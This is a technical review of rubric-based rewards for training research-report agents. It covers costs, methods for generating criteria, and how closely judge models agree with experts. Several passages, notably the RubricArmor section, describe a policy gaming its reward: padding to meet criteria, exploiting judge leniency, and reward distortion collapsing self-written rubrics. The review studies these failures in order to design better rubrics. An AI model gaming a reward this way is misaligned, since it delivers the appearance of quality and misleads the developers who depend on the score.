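If the judge grades one criterion per call, it has to reread the report each time. That rereading makes up over 90% of the cost, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of criteria. With all the criteria in one call, each extra criterion adds only about a tenth of a cent. Some model providers charge less for text they have just processed, which would narrow the gap. A judge that reasons at length before each verdict would cost more either way. The most expensive option in the table costs about 4% of what the experts would charge.

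Judging a report can cost more than producing it. In Huang and colleagues' records, the model calls for one report cost from about $0.01 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to $2.13 with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. For the cheapest agent, judging a report cost about 22 times as much as researching and writing it. A university group that trains a small model may therefore need a cheap judge or a short rubric, but a large lab has little financial reason to use fewer criteria.

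### A vendor's case for expensive tasks

The more compute a developer spends on each task, the more a bad task wastes. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, used this argument to predict that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They published it through Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and would benefit if labs agreed. They calculate the compute cost of one task as follows:

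**500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run**

They then assume that a lab uses each task five times, including research runs and the final run, and estimate a total of $2,400 over the task's life.

Several of these inputs are high for a research agent. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025, so it measures what the compute could have earned, which may be well above the cost of running it. Attempts at difficult tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and Erdil and colleagues projected a fivefold increase within a year. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 used 16. The lifetime figure falls to $600 with 16 rollouts and to $300 with 8. Their numbers imply $7.50 per rollout, more than three times the cost of the most expensive agent in Huang and colleagues' records.

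Whatever the exact figure, saving $100 on a rubric is a poor bargain if a flawed one can waste several hundred dollars of compute. But Erdil and colleagues offer no experiment in which more expensive tasks produced a better model, and a high price doesn't guarantee a good rubric. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were still below the predicted level.

### Where an expert hour goes furthest

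At 28 hours per rubric and one hour per report, writing a rubric takes as much expert time as grading 28 reports. With 8 rollouts per pass, the rubric starts to save expert time in the fourth pass. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 rollouts per pass and five passes, in which case the rubric takes 28 expert hours and grading every report would take 320. These comparisons ignore the small cost of running the judge.

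Writing rubrics for all 9,000 questions at the pace of ResearchRubrics would take about 250,000 hours and cost $23.7 million in pay. The largest labs could afford that, given that Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. Most other developers could not, so they have a strong reason to let models write the criteria.

A smaller developer might have 200 expert hours, which cost $19,000 at $95 an hour. The table shows how much work those hours would cover, assuming that reviewing a machine-written rubric takes 3 hours, as in *Deep Research Bench II*, and that grading or comparing reports takes an hour.

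| Use of 200 expert hours | What they cover |
|---|---|
| Writing rubrics from scratch | 7 questions |
| Reviewing machine-written rubrics | 66 questions |
| Grading reports during training | 200 of 72,000 reports |
| Auditing the judge, with two experts per report | 100 reports, or 2,600 verdicts |
| Comparing reports from before and after training | 200 pairs |

Grading during training is the worst use of experts' time. Each grade affects one update, and the policy then produces new reports. Seven new rubrics would also make little difference to a set of 9,000 questions, but could matter a lot in a small test set.

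Expert grading has much more effect when it is used to audit the judge. A developer who checks 2,600 verdicts can see which kinds of criteria the judge tends to get wrong. Fixing one such error, for example by rewording the judge's instructions, improves the reward for every later report it would have affected. The audit also doesn't need to grow with the training set, because a sample of 100 reports is about as informative for 90,000 questions as for 9,000.

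To find what the rubrics leave out, experts have to compare whole reports without seeing the rubric or knowing which version of the policy wrote them. An audit can't show these gaps, because the experts in it apply the same criteria as the judge. With 200 pairs of reports, a developer could estimate how often experts prefer the trained policy's report, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If rubric scores rise while experts show no preference, the criteria probably need work.

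A developer with a few hundred expert hours should divide them between auditing the judge and comparing final reports. Additional hours are best spent on criteria, starting with the gaps that the comparisons reveal. In the same amount of time, experts can review draft criteria for about nine times as many questions as they can write criteria for from scratch, although they may accept a draft's priorities too readily. This order is based on what each use costs and how many reports it affects. Testing it would mean training the same policy several times, dividing the same number of expert hours differently each time.

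## Having models write the criteria

The easiest way to get a rubric is to give a language model the question and have it write the criteria. But without knowledge of the subject, the model can't write criteria for what a good answer should contain. For a question about lung damage from artificial turf, a model with little such knowledge can still require a clear structure, balance and citations. Nearly every competent report would meet these criteria, and none would lose marks for overlooking the size of the plastic particles, which affects how deep into the lungs they travel.

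*RubricRAG* (2026) compared machine-written rubrics with human-written ones. Rubrics the model wrote from the question alone were broadly sensible but generic. They left out details and resembled the human rubrics only moderately. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions reduced missing and invented criteria but increased overlap between criteria. The resulting rubrics still fell short of the human ones, and the method requires existing good rubrics.

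Poor criteria can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a test on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a simple machine-written one.

The main remedies get the missing knowledge from web searches, a fixed collection of documents, experts' preferences between reports, or deliberate attempts to cheat the rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the conference version of *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues instead rewrite the criteria during training, which a later section covers.

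### Searching before writing

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing a rubric as a research task. Their method, DR-Rubric, gives a model a question and a search tool, with instructions to research the question without answering it. The model must find the facts that a correct answer needs, the main views on disputed points, what separates expert from superficial knowledge, and the mistakes models usually make. It can search up to ten times, and each search builds on the earlier ones. A second prompt then instructs the model to treat its findings as the truth and turn them into criteria, each of which either requires some content or rules out an error. All criteria count equally, so the reward is the share that the report meets.

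The policy was the open model Qwen3-8B. Mei and colleagues first taught it tool use from 1,000 examples, then ran GRPO on 1,000 questions from existing datasets. They repeated the training with criteria from different sources. In some runs the policy wrote its own criteria, then wrote new ones for each further round of training on the same 1,000 questions.

| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | GPQA |
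|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| The datasets' own criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5, after searching | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini, after searching | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy, one round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| The policy, three rounds | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

ResearchQA scores answers to academic questions against rubrics, and DeepResearch Bench compares reports with reference reports. Trained on criteria written by GPT-5, the policy gained about four points on both benchmarks. It beat the version trained on the datasets' own criteria by half a point or less. That difference may be noise, since Mei and colleagues used at most 400 questions per benchmark and DeepResearch Bench has only 100.

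Searching makes the criteria more specific, but they can still be poor. For the artificial turf question, one part of GPT-5's rubric concerns breathing rates. It has five levels, from a single figure for an adult up to the volumes of air that adults and children breathe in a two-hour session, with upper and lower bounds. A judge can check this easily, but a worried parent would hardly notice if the answer left it out. One of the policy's own criteria requires the answer to mention the lack of long-term studies "as stated in the report", apparently referring to the background research, which the judge isn't given. Mei and colleagues count a rubric as verifiable if it contains a numerical threshold, and 96.4% of GPT-5's rubrics do. That doesn't show whether the number is right or worth asking for.

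Letting the policy write its own criteria removes the need for a stronger model, but training breaks down after a few rounds. When Mei and colleagues tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on three research and search benchmarks fell from 51.3 after two rounds to 22.7 after four, and training failed completely in the fifth. Each round trained the next rubric writer on a reward that the previous writer had already distorted.

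Before the benchmark scores collapsed, the share of rewards at either extreme (0 or at least 0.99) rose from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third. Mei and colleagues suggest stopping when this share exceeds 15% and has more than doubled since the previous round. The same warning sign appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a general threshold.

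### Starting from the evidence

A rubric written from the question alone may require something that no source supports, or omit something that the agent could have found, because a question rarely shows what evidence exists. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting the evidence first, then having a model derive both the question and the criteria from it. The evidence comes from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers, and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

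This invented example follows the instructions that Zhu and colleagues gave their models. Suppose the starting topic is corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting. A model turns it into a broad question about how companies report their social and environmental conduct, and retrieves documents. It uses these to propose up to six narrower questions, perhaps about reporting standards, readers and legal duties. It then retrieves documents for each question and divides the question again. A branch ends after three levels, or sooner if the model finds no supporting documents or nothing useful to add. The resulting "evidence tree" has 54 questions on average, about 39 of which are "leaves", the questions at the ends of branches. The model also extracts short factual statements from the documents.

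Next, the model picks a few leaves that cover different sides of the topic. Here it might choose these four:

- SASB standards cover issues likely to affect a company's finances, and mainly serve investors.
- GRI standards cover a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people, and serve many groups.
- The AA1000 standard tells companies to identify their stakeholders and respond to their concerns.
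- A 2014 EU directive requires some companies with more than 500 employees to report on social and environmental matters.

The model merges the first two into a question about how standards for investors differ from broader ones, and the last two into a question about who influences what companies disclose. It then merges those two questions into the training question: how do narrow and broad approaches to CSR reporting differ in scope and audience, and who decides what a company has to disclose?

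The same model writes at least five criteria, each with a weight between 0 and 1. A factual criterion requires particular information and comes with supporting statements from the leaves. A logical criterion requires reasoning, such as a comparison or a conclusion, and comes with no evidence.

A second model, GPT-5.1, audits the question and criteria. Suppose a draft criterion requires the report to give the 500-employee threshold. The auditor is instructed to avoid making narrow details compulsory, so it might require only that the report mention a legal duty on some large companies. It can't add outside facts, because every revised factual criterion must rest on the chosen leaves.

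During training, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the report fully meets it, a 2 that an essential part is missing, and a 0 that the content is absent or wrong. One report might score as follows:

| Finished criterion | Type | Weight | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASB standards cover financially relevant issues and serve investors | factual | 0.9 | 4 |
| GRI standards cover wider effects and serve many groups | factual | 0.9 | 3 |
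| AA1000 tells companies to identify and respond to stakeholders | factual | 0.5 | 0 |
| The law obliges some large companies to report | factual | 0.5 | 4 |
| The report compares the approaches by scope and audience, and draws a conclusion | logical | 0.8 | 2 |

Dividing each score by 4 and taking the weighted average gives:

**(0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 3.6 = 0.69**

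This report loses marks for leaving out AA1000, although a good report could use a different standard. The rubric also has no penalties, because the auditor is instructed to treat negative criteria as a problem. Removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of the auditor's revisions. A separate citation reward, which makes up 20% of the total, may catch some unsupported claims.

The criteria are also only as current as the documents. The EU superseded its 2014 directive in 2022, so a rubric built from a 2018 encyclopedia would reward answers that describe the old law. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may not suit clinical, legal or fast-changing subjects, and that questions built from documents may differ from what users ask.

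### What the evidence trees achieved

Zhu and colleagues spent $180 in model fees, or about two cents per question, to produce 9,064 questions with an average of seven criteria each. A rubric written by experts working at the pace of those in ResearchRubrics would cost roughly $2,600 per question.

They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions for 750 GPU-hours. It averaged 68.3 across three research benchmarks, while DR Tulu, which is the same size, averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU-hours. Hardware and search speed could explain some of the difference in GPU-hours, but DR Tulu also used 6.8 times as many rollouts. In this comparison, DR Tulu scored 43.4 on DeepResearch Bench with live web search. Mei and colleagues reported only 35.5 for DR Tulu with a fixed set of documents, so the 43.0 they reported for DR-Rubric is weak evidence that it beats DR Tulu.

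To isolate the effect of the trees, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the criteria. After a shorter training run, the full method averaged 67.1. Criteria from a model that saw only the question gave 64.8, and criteria from a model that first searched with the question gave 63.3.

The results don't clearly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the tree provides most of the signal. Without the auditor's revisions, the tree-based criteria averaged 65.6, only 0.8 points above the criteria from a model that saw just the question. Revision added the other 1.5 points of the lead. The auditor contributed heavily, changing 91.5% of the draft question-and-rubric pairs and dropping another 7.9%. It doesn't have to be a very strong model, though, because the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as well in the same role, at 67.0.

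Tree-based criteria did better in a more direct test. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a date. The tree-based criteria scored the original higher than the altered version in about 94% of cases, compared with 87% for the search-based criteria. But the reports came from the policy trained on tree-based criteria, and that policy had learned to include the kind of facts those criteria check. Reports from an unrelated agent would have made the test fairer.

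### Learning from experts' preferences

Experts can say which of two reports they prefer much faster than they can write a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such preferences to train a model that writes criteria. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

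During training, the rubric writer produces several rubrics for each question. A judge scores both reports in a pair against each rubric, from 1 to 10 per criterion. A rubric earns +1 if the report the experts preferred gets the higher total, and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller adjustments penalise broken formatting and reward rubrics that another judge rates as relevant and complete. GRPO then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that earn higher rewards. The trained rubric writer needs only a question as input, so developers can use it on new questions without collecting more expert preferences.

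Lv and colleagues tested the criteria on pairs they had held back, about 565 of them, then used them to train a research agent:

| Source of the criteria | Agreement with experts | Agent's score on DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, from the question alone | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| A model fine-tuned to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
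| The preference-trained rubric writer | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric predicted which report the experts preferred no better than chance. GPT-5's criteria did better, but GPT-5 did almost as well, at 60.3%, when it scored each report without a rubric. Only training on the experts' preferences produced a clear improvement.

The training results are harder to interpret. The preference-trained writer's criteria were only five points better than GPT-5's at predicting preferences, but training on them improved the agent by 7.5 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5's. This is possibly because they gave similar reports more widely separated scores, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group. The gain may also depend on the agent's workflow. Lv and colleagues ran this comparison with an agent that updates its notes, plan and draft as it reads. A simpler workflow with the same rubric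 writer reached 45.2.

The rubric writer's 65.7% is probably further from the practical ceiling than Lv and colleagues suggest. They set the ceiling at 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed on a pair, but the rubric writer had to predict the majority of three experts, which is easier than predicting one. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two of the three sided with the majority on the rest, so an average expert matched the majority about 86% of the time. That figure is too high for a ceiling because each expert's own vote helped make the majority, but the real ceiling is probably well above 71.4%.

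Preferences also leave out some of what matters in research. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors and kept the best two for each question before showing them to the experts. This made the comparisons more demanding, but it gave the rubric writer few examples of how much experts mind errors.

The method also needs expert labour. At an hour per comparison, the rough figure from the previous section, 17,000 judgements would take as long as writing about 600 rubrics from scratch. The method saves expert time only if developers use the rubric writer on many more than 600 questions.

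### Attacking the rubric before training

A policy in training will eventually find answers that score well without being good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a model look for such answers in advance and repair the rubric before the policy sees it. Their method, RubricArmor, needs only the question and a language model:

1. A model writes a first rubric.
2. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
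3. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
4. A repairing model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.
5. The next attack targets the revised rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also checked its location.

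Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that had them. The number of criteria hardly grew during the process, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

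They then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chat questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, the smallest model's win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 22.8% with the best competing rubrics.

None of these experiments involved a research agent. An attack counts only if the bad answer gets full marks. That suits a chat rubric with four or five criteria, but a report can fail half of a 26-criterion rubric and still raise its score with padding that meets one more criterion. Every role except the judge uses the same underlying model. If that model can't detect that an answer leaves out a crucial study, it will neither attack that gap nor repair it. Combining the attacks with evidence from searches might help, but Yang and colleagues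 did not test this.

### Do these criteria match expert ones?

Mei and colleagues conclude that training with the policy's own criteria produces benchmark scores that match or exceed those from training with the datasets' criteria, which they call expert-authored. That label overstates the experts' role. Of the 1,000 questions, 400 came from *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose criteria Zhu and colleagues describe as machine-generated. Another 300 came from ResearchQA, which draws its criteria partly from survey articles and partly from a model's own knowledge. Only the 200 HealthBench questions clearly came with criteria written by experts.

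The table shows what people contributed to the tests of each method.

| Method | Human evidence | Benchmarks graded by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| DR-Rubric | physicians wrote some of the criteria in the comparison run | three research and search benchmarks |
| DeepRubric | three people compared 30 pairs of finished reports | three research benchmarks |
| Preference-trained rubric writer | experts' preferences on about 565 pairs | DeepResearch Bench |
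| RubricArmor | existing labels for the better of two answers | three chat benchmarks |

The preference-trained criteria writer has the strongest human evidence, but that evidence covers only choosing between reports. Lv and colleagues note that they did not audit the individual criteria.

In a blind comparison, human raters preferred DeepRubric's report to DR Tulu's in 12 cases and DR Tulu's in 8, with 10 ties. Twenty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about half the time. DeepRubric also led 15 to 7 on factual support, which is more encouraging but could still be chance. According to the *DeepRubric* project page, Zhu and colleagues left the generated data out of their release, so outsiders can't easily check the criteria.

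Mei and colleagues also evaluated DR-Rubric with multiple-choice tests, which don't depend on a judge. With GPT-5's criteria, the policy gained 3.2 points on GPQA but lost 1.5 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. These tests measure whether training improved or damaged the model's knowledge and reasoning, not whether it writes better reports.

Some benchmarks make a similar claim with even less checking of the criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) generates many candidate criteria for 104 financial questions and keeps those that give consistent verdicts and distinguish between the systems under test. Its human check compared the judge's verdicts with experts' on a sample, which can show that the judge applies a criterion correctly but not that the criterion belongs in the rubric. *RubricAtlas* (2026) starts from better material, recurring requirements extracted from expert reports,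 but its human check was an audit of a sample by the paper's first author.

Studies that compare machine-written criteria directly with human ones, including *RubricRAG* and Skalnes and colleagues' editing experiment, find a gap between them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes an experiment on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, where replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The difference would probably be smaller on easier pairs. The survey also reports that rubrics from one model resemble each other but differ considerably from those of other models, so they can't all match what experts would ask for.

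However, none of these studies tested the four methods above. A developer could test three of them by having each write criteria for the questions in ResearchRubrics and comparing those criteria with the existing human-written ones. DeepRubric is harder to test this way because it chooses its own questions.

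## Choosing a judge model and checking it against experts

A rubric affects training only through the judge that applies it, and the judge can give verdicts that an expert would not. For example, it might pass a report that merely mentions stakeholders when the criterion asks for an explanation. Even if every verdict is right, the total score can rank reports in the wrong order when the rubric leaves out something experts care about or gives minor items too much weight. Checking verdicts won't reveal this problem, so experts also have to rate or rank whole reports.

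### How to measure agreement

The share of verdicts on which a judge and an expert agree can mislead, because most criteria may have the same answer. Suppose both grade the same 100 criteria:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 84 of the 100 items. A judge that passed everything without reading the report would agree with this expert on 80.

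Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each type of verdict, so it gives a low score to the lazy judge, which always answers "met". The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each gave it. Here it is 144/160, or 0.90, for "met" and 24/40, or 0.60, for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.75. The lazy judge would get 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

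Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If both graders handed out their 80 passes at random, they would both say "met" 64% of the time and both say "not met" 4% of the time, which makes 68%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they actually cover:

**kappa = (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.50**

A judge that passes every answer has a kappa of zero. In *Autorubric*, a judge grading college chemistry answers matched the human grader on 27 of 29 answers (93%) for one criterion, but its kappa was also zero. Nearly every answer met the criterion, so a judge could have reached 93% by passing them all. With so few failing answers, the test can't show whether the judge would recognise one.

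Neither measure has an inherent passing score, so researchers usually compare the judge's agreement with experts to the agreement between two experts who grade the same reports separately. A kappa of 0.60 is poor if two experts reach 0.90 on the same criteria, but respectable if they also reach 0.60. Experts often disagree with each other, and physicians, for example, split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases.

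A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that every criterion has a right answer and that each expert misses it 10% of the time, at random. Two experts will then both be right on 81% of verdicts and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A judge that was always right would agree with either of them on 90%. A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as reliable as a single expert, provided that its errors are as random as theirs. This condition matters a great deal in training because experts' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of reports, while a judge that always passes a heading with nothing useful under it will reward the policy for that heading every time.

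### How closely judges match experts

Four studies compared judges with people verdict by verdict. The table gives each study's main result for verdicts of "met" or "not met".

| Study | What they graded | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 303 research reports | macro-F1 0.72 to 0.76 | – |
| Akyürek and colleagues | two models' answers to 101 legal and financial questions | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |
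| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 verdicts on financial reports | kappa 0.69 | kappa 0.62 |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,695 verdicts on 12 research reports | macro-F1 0.89 | kappa 0.84, with three verdicts |

Where a direct comparison is possible, judge models do about as well as a second expert. Akyürek and colleagues' two best judges had a slightly higher kappa than the experts but a slightly lower macro-F1 (0.80 against 0.81). The comparison used chat answers, which are much shorter than research reports.

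The evidence from *FinResearchBench II* is closer to the task. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each graded the same items as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, a judge and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of verdicts, and two analysts agreed on 81.1%. If errors were random and independent, these rates would imply that analysts were wrong on about 11% of verdicts and judges on about 6%. The figure for judges is probably too low, since language models may share mistakes that analysts would not make.

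The same study reports 98.7% agreement between judges and analysts, but this figure excludes the hard cases because it covers only the 2,867 verdicts on which the three judges were unanimous and the three analysts were too. When the judges split, the analysts also split 60% of the time, compared with 17% when the judges were unanimous. A developer with few expert hours could therefore run several judges and send experts the verdicts on which the judges disagree.

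Huang and colleagues' figure is the highest in the table, probably for reasons that have little to do with the judge. Each of their criteria asks whether the report states one relationship described in Wikipedia, which is easier to check than whether a report weighs its evidence well. They also compared the judge with labels for which a third annotator had resolved disagreements, rather than with one person's opinion. In *FinResearchBench II*, a similar change alone raised kappa from 0.69, between one judge and one analyst, to 0.81, between the majority of the judges and the majority of the analysts.

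Sharma and colleagues estimate that the gap between their judges and the best human agreement is at least 12 to 17 points. The judges were somewhat less reliable on criteria about citations and combining sources, but more reliable on mandatory criteria, which is reassuring because those carry the most weight.

How useful an agreement figure is also depends on how the annotators worked. Huang and colleagues' annotators could not see each other's labels or the judges' verdicts. In the DualGraph study, annotators agreed with 97.5% of the judge's verdicts, but they saw the judge's reasoning before deciding. People tend to accept a plausible explanation, particularly if the alternative is to search a long report for a passage that may not exist. The 97.5% figure shows that the judge's reasoning seldom looked wrong to the annotators, but it is weaker evidence than a lower figure from blind grading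 because they might have reached different verdicts on their own.

### Where judges disagree with each other

Comparing two judges takes no expert time and shows which criteria are hard to apply. *Autorubric* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three commercial agents' reports on 65 questions about AI research. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of verdicts for critical-analysis criteria, compared with 14–15% for criteria requiring a list of items or depth, although the lower rates come from only 27 and 84 verdicts. The direction of the difference is plausible, since it is easier to check whether a report lists four methods than whether it assesses their limitations properly.

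The judges also agreed less often on better reports. They gave the same verdict on 82.9% of criteria for the weakest agent, xAI's, and on 75.4% for the strongest, Google's. Omissions in a poor report are easy to detect, while a good report often has a passage that may or may not be enough to meet the criterion. If training follows the same pattern, the verdicts will become less reliable as the policy improves.

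Two judges in *RubricAtlas* agreed much more closely on whether reports contained required content than on whether the reports were sound. The judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, checked 989 financial reports for required content, and their kappa was 0.71 over 81,469 pairs of verdicts. They also looked for ten general kinds of flaw in the reports' facts, evidence and reasoning. The median kappa for these flaws was 0.16, and even for calculation errors it was only 0.29. For one rule, about the qualifications attached to sources, one judge flagged 341 passages of analysis and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common.

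The content checks specified exactly what to look for, whereas the flaw rules left the judges to decide what counts as, for example, overstated. DeepSeek's model was also set to reason less on the flaw rules than on the content checks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a penalty for "weak reasoning" would make the reward depend heavily on the choice of judge. Penalizing one specific mistake, such as treating a company's revenue as its profit, should make the reward depend much less on that choice.

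Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *RubricAtlas* reports a check of 300 of the content verdicts by its first author, a finance graduate student, who did not see the judges' answers. Kappa between the author and the two judges was 0.49 and 0.43, compared with 0.71 between the judges. The sample oversampled cases where the judges disagreed, and in each of these one judge had to differ from the author, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest. They are still a reason not to treat agreement between models as a substitute for an expert check.

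A judge that sees only the report can tell that a claim has a citation, but not whether the source supports it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report-writing tasks, therefore checks sources in a separate step. A model extracts the claims and links each one to a source, including claims that rely on a citation several sentences earlier. It then retrieves the cited page and checks the claim against it. With GPT-5-mini as the checker, F1 against expert labels was 0.92 when the model saw the whole page and 0.87 when it saw only the excerpts that seemed relevant.

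### Whether to give partial credit

Many judges can also return a verdict of "partly met", worth half the criterion's weight. Agreement is much lower with this third verdict. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for all three of their judges, with losses ranging from 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to more than 23 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

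However, neither study asked the judges to grade again with only two options. The judges chose among three verdicts, and the researchers then counted "partly met" as "not met", for judges and people alike. The judges didn't become any better at reading reports. Merging two verdicts simply removed the disagreements between them, as this invented example shows:

| | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
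|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 52 | 8 | 0 |
| Expert: partly met | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Expert: not met | 0 | 6 | 14 |

With three verdicts, the expert and the judge agree on 72 of 100 cases, and macro-F1 is 0.62. The middle verdict, "partly met", lowers macro-F1 the most. Its F1 is 0.30 because the graders disagree about where it borders both "met" and "not met". Counting "partly met" as "not met" raises agreement to 84 cases and macro-F1 to 0.83.

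In this example, the reward is slightly more accurate with partial credit, even though its macro-F1 is 21 points lower. With partial credit, the 28 disagreements each move a verdict by half a point, for a total error of 14 points. Without it, the 16 remaining disagreements each move a verdict by a full point, for a total of 16.

Dropping partial credit also loses information that training could use. Suppose a criterion asks who reads narrow reports on corporate social responsibility and who reads broad ones. A rollout that covers only the readers of narrow reports would score the same as one that covers neither. If no rollout in the group covered both, GRPO would get no training signal from the difference between them.

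Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Their evidence that it doesn't help is thin. Partial credit raised all three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points and left their order unchanged, but three agents are too few for a strong test. A fairer test would compare how well scores with and without partial credit match experts' rankings of several similar reports.

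Splitting the criterion into two yes-or-no criteria, each with half the weight, usually keeps the intermediate score and gives the judge a clear question each time. For example, one criterion can be for the readers of narrow reports and the other for the readers of broad ones. The criterion has to be split by content. In the chemistry test in *Autorubric*, one criterion gave credit for a partial explanation, and the judge matched the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers, tending to give credit where the grader had not.

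### Choosing the model

Strong judge models from different companies perform about equally well. Averaged over the three agents in Sharma and colleagues' study, macro-F1 was 0.735 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.734 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.723 for GPT-5. Smaller models can do worse. Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.60 for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1. They used o4-mini for the benchmark because it was as good as GPT-4.1 and cost less.

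Very small models may be useless as judges. *Autorubric* compared judges on 80 chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the reference label 60% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 19%. Llama's kappa was about zero. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of how well these judges match human judgement, but the differences between them are large.

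Voting did not make up for weak judges. Taking several votes from the same model raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4 points. A panel of all three models was 57% accurate, worse than Gemini alone. *Autorubric* ran each set-up only once, so some of these changes may be noise. A developer would still do better to spend the money on one good judge than on several poor ones.

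Judges also vary from run to run. In *FinResearchBench II*, a judge received about a hundred criteria for each report in a single prompt and graded the report three times. The three gradings differed on 9% of the verdicts. The rate was 10% for criteria about insight and 7% for criteria about following instructions. Random changes slow learning because they add noise to each group's scores, but they don't favour any particular kind of report.

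A judge's strictness affects GRPO training only if it varies between reports, because taking five points off every report leaves the advantages unchanged. In practice, it does vary. In the *Autorubric* comparison, Gemini 3 Flash scored all three agents higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, by 15 points for OpenAI's agent but only 4 for xAI's. Experts did not determine which judge was right. If Gemini was too generous, a policy trained with it could increase its reward by imitating whatever earned OpenAI's reports the extra points.

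A judge may prefer writing from its own model family. *FinResearchBench II* tested this by removing judges from the panel one at a time. Without the Gemini judge, Google's agent stayed in third place. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could detect only a bias large enough to change the ranking of ten products.

### Does the total score rank reports as experts would?

Good verdicts do not guarantee a good ranking. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports, one by each of six agents on each of 12 questions. The experts gave each report marks from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent had written it or how the judge had scored it. Huang and colleagues then compared the experts' ranking with the rubric's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

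When the score was the share of criteria met, its average correlation with overall quality was 0.60. With six reports, a ranking would have this correlation if it moved the best report to fourth place and swapped the bottom two. The final formula reached 0.83, which is equivalent to swapping first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth. The final correlations for breadth and depth were 0.78 and 0.81.

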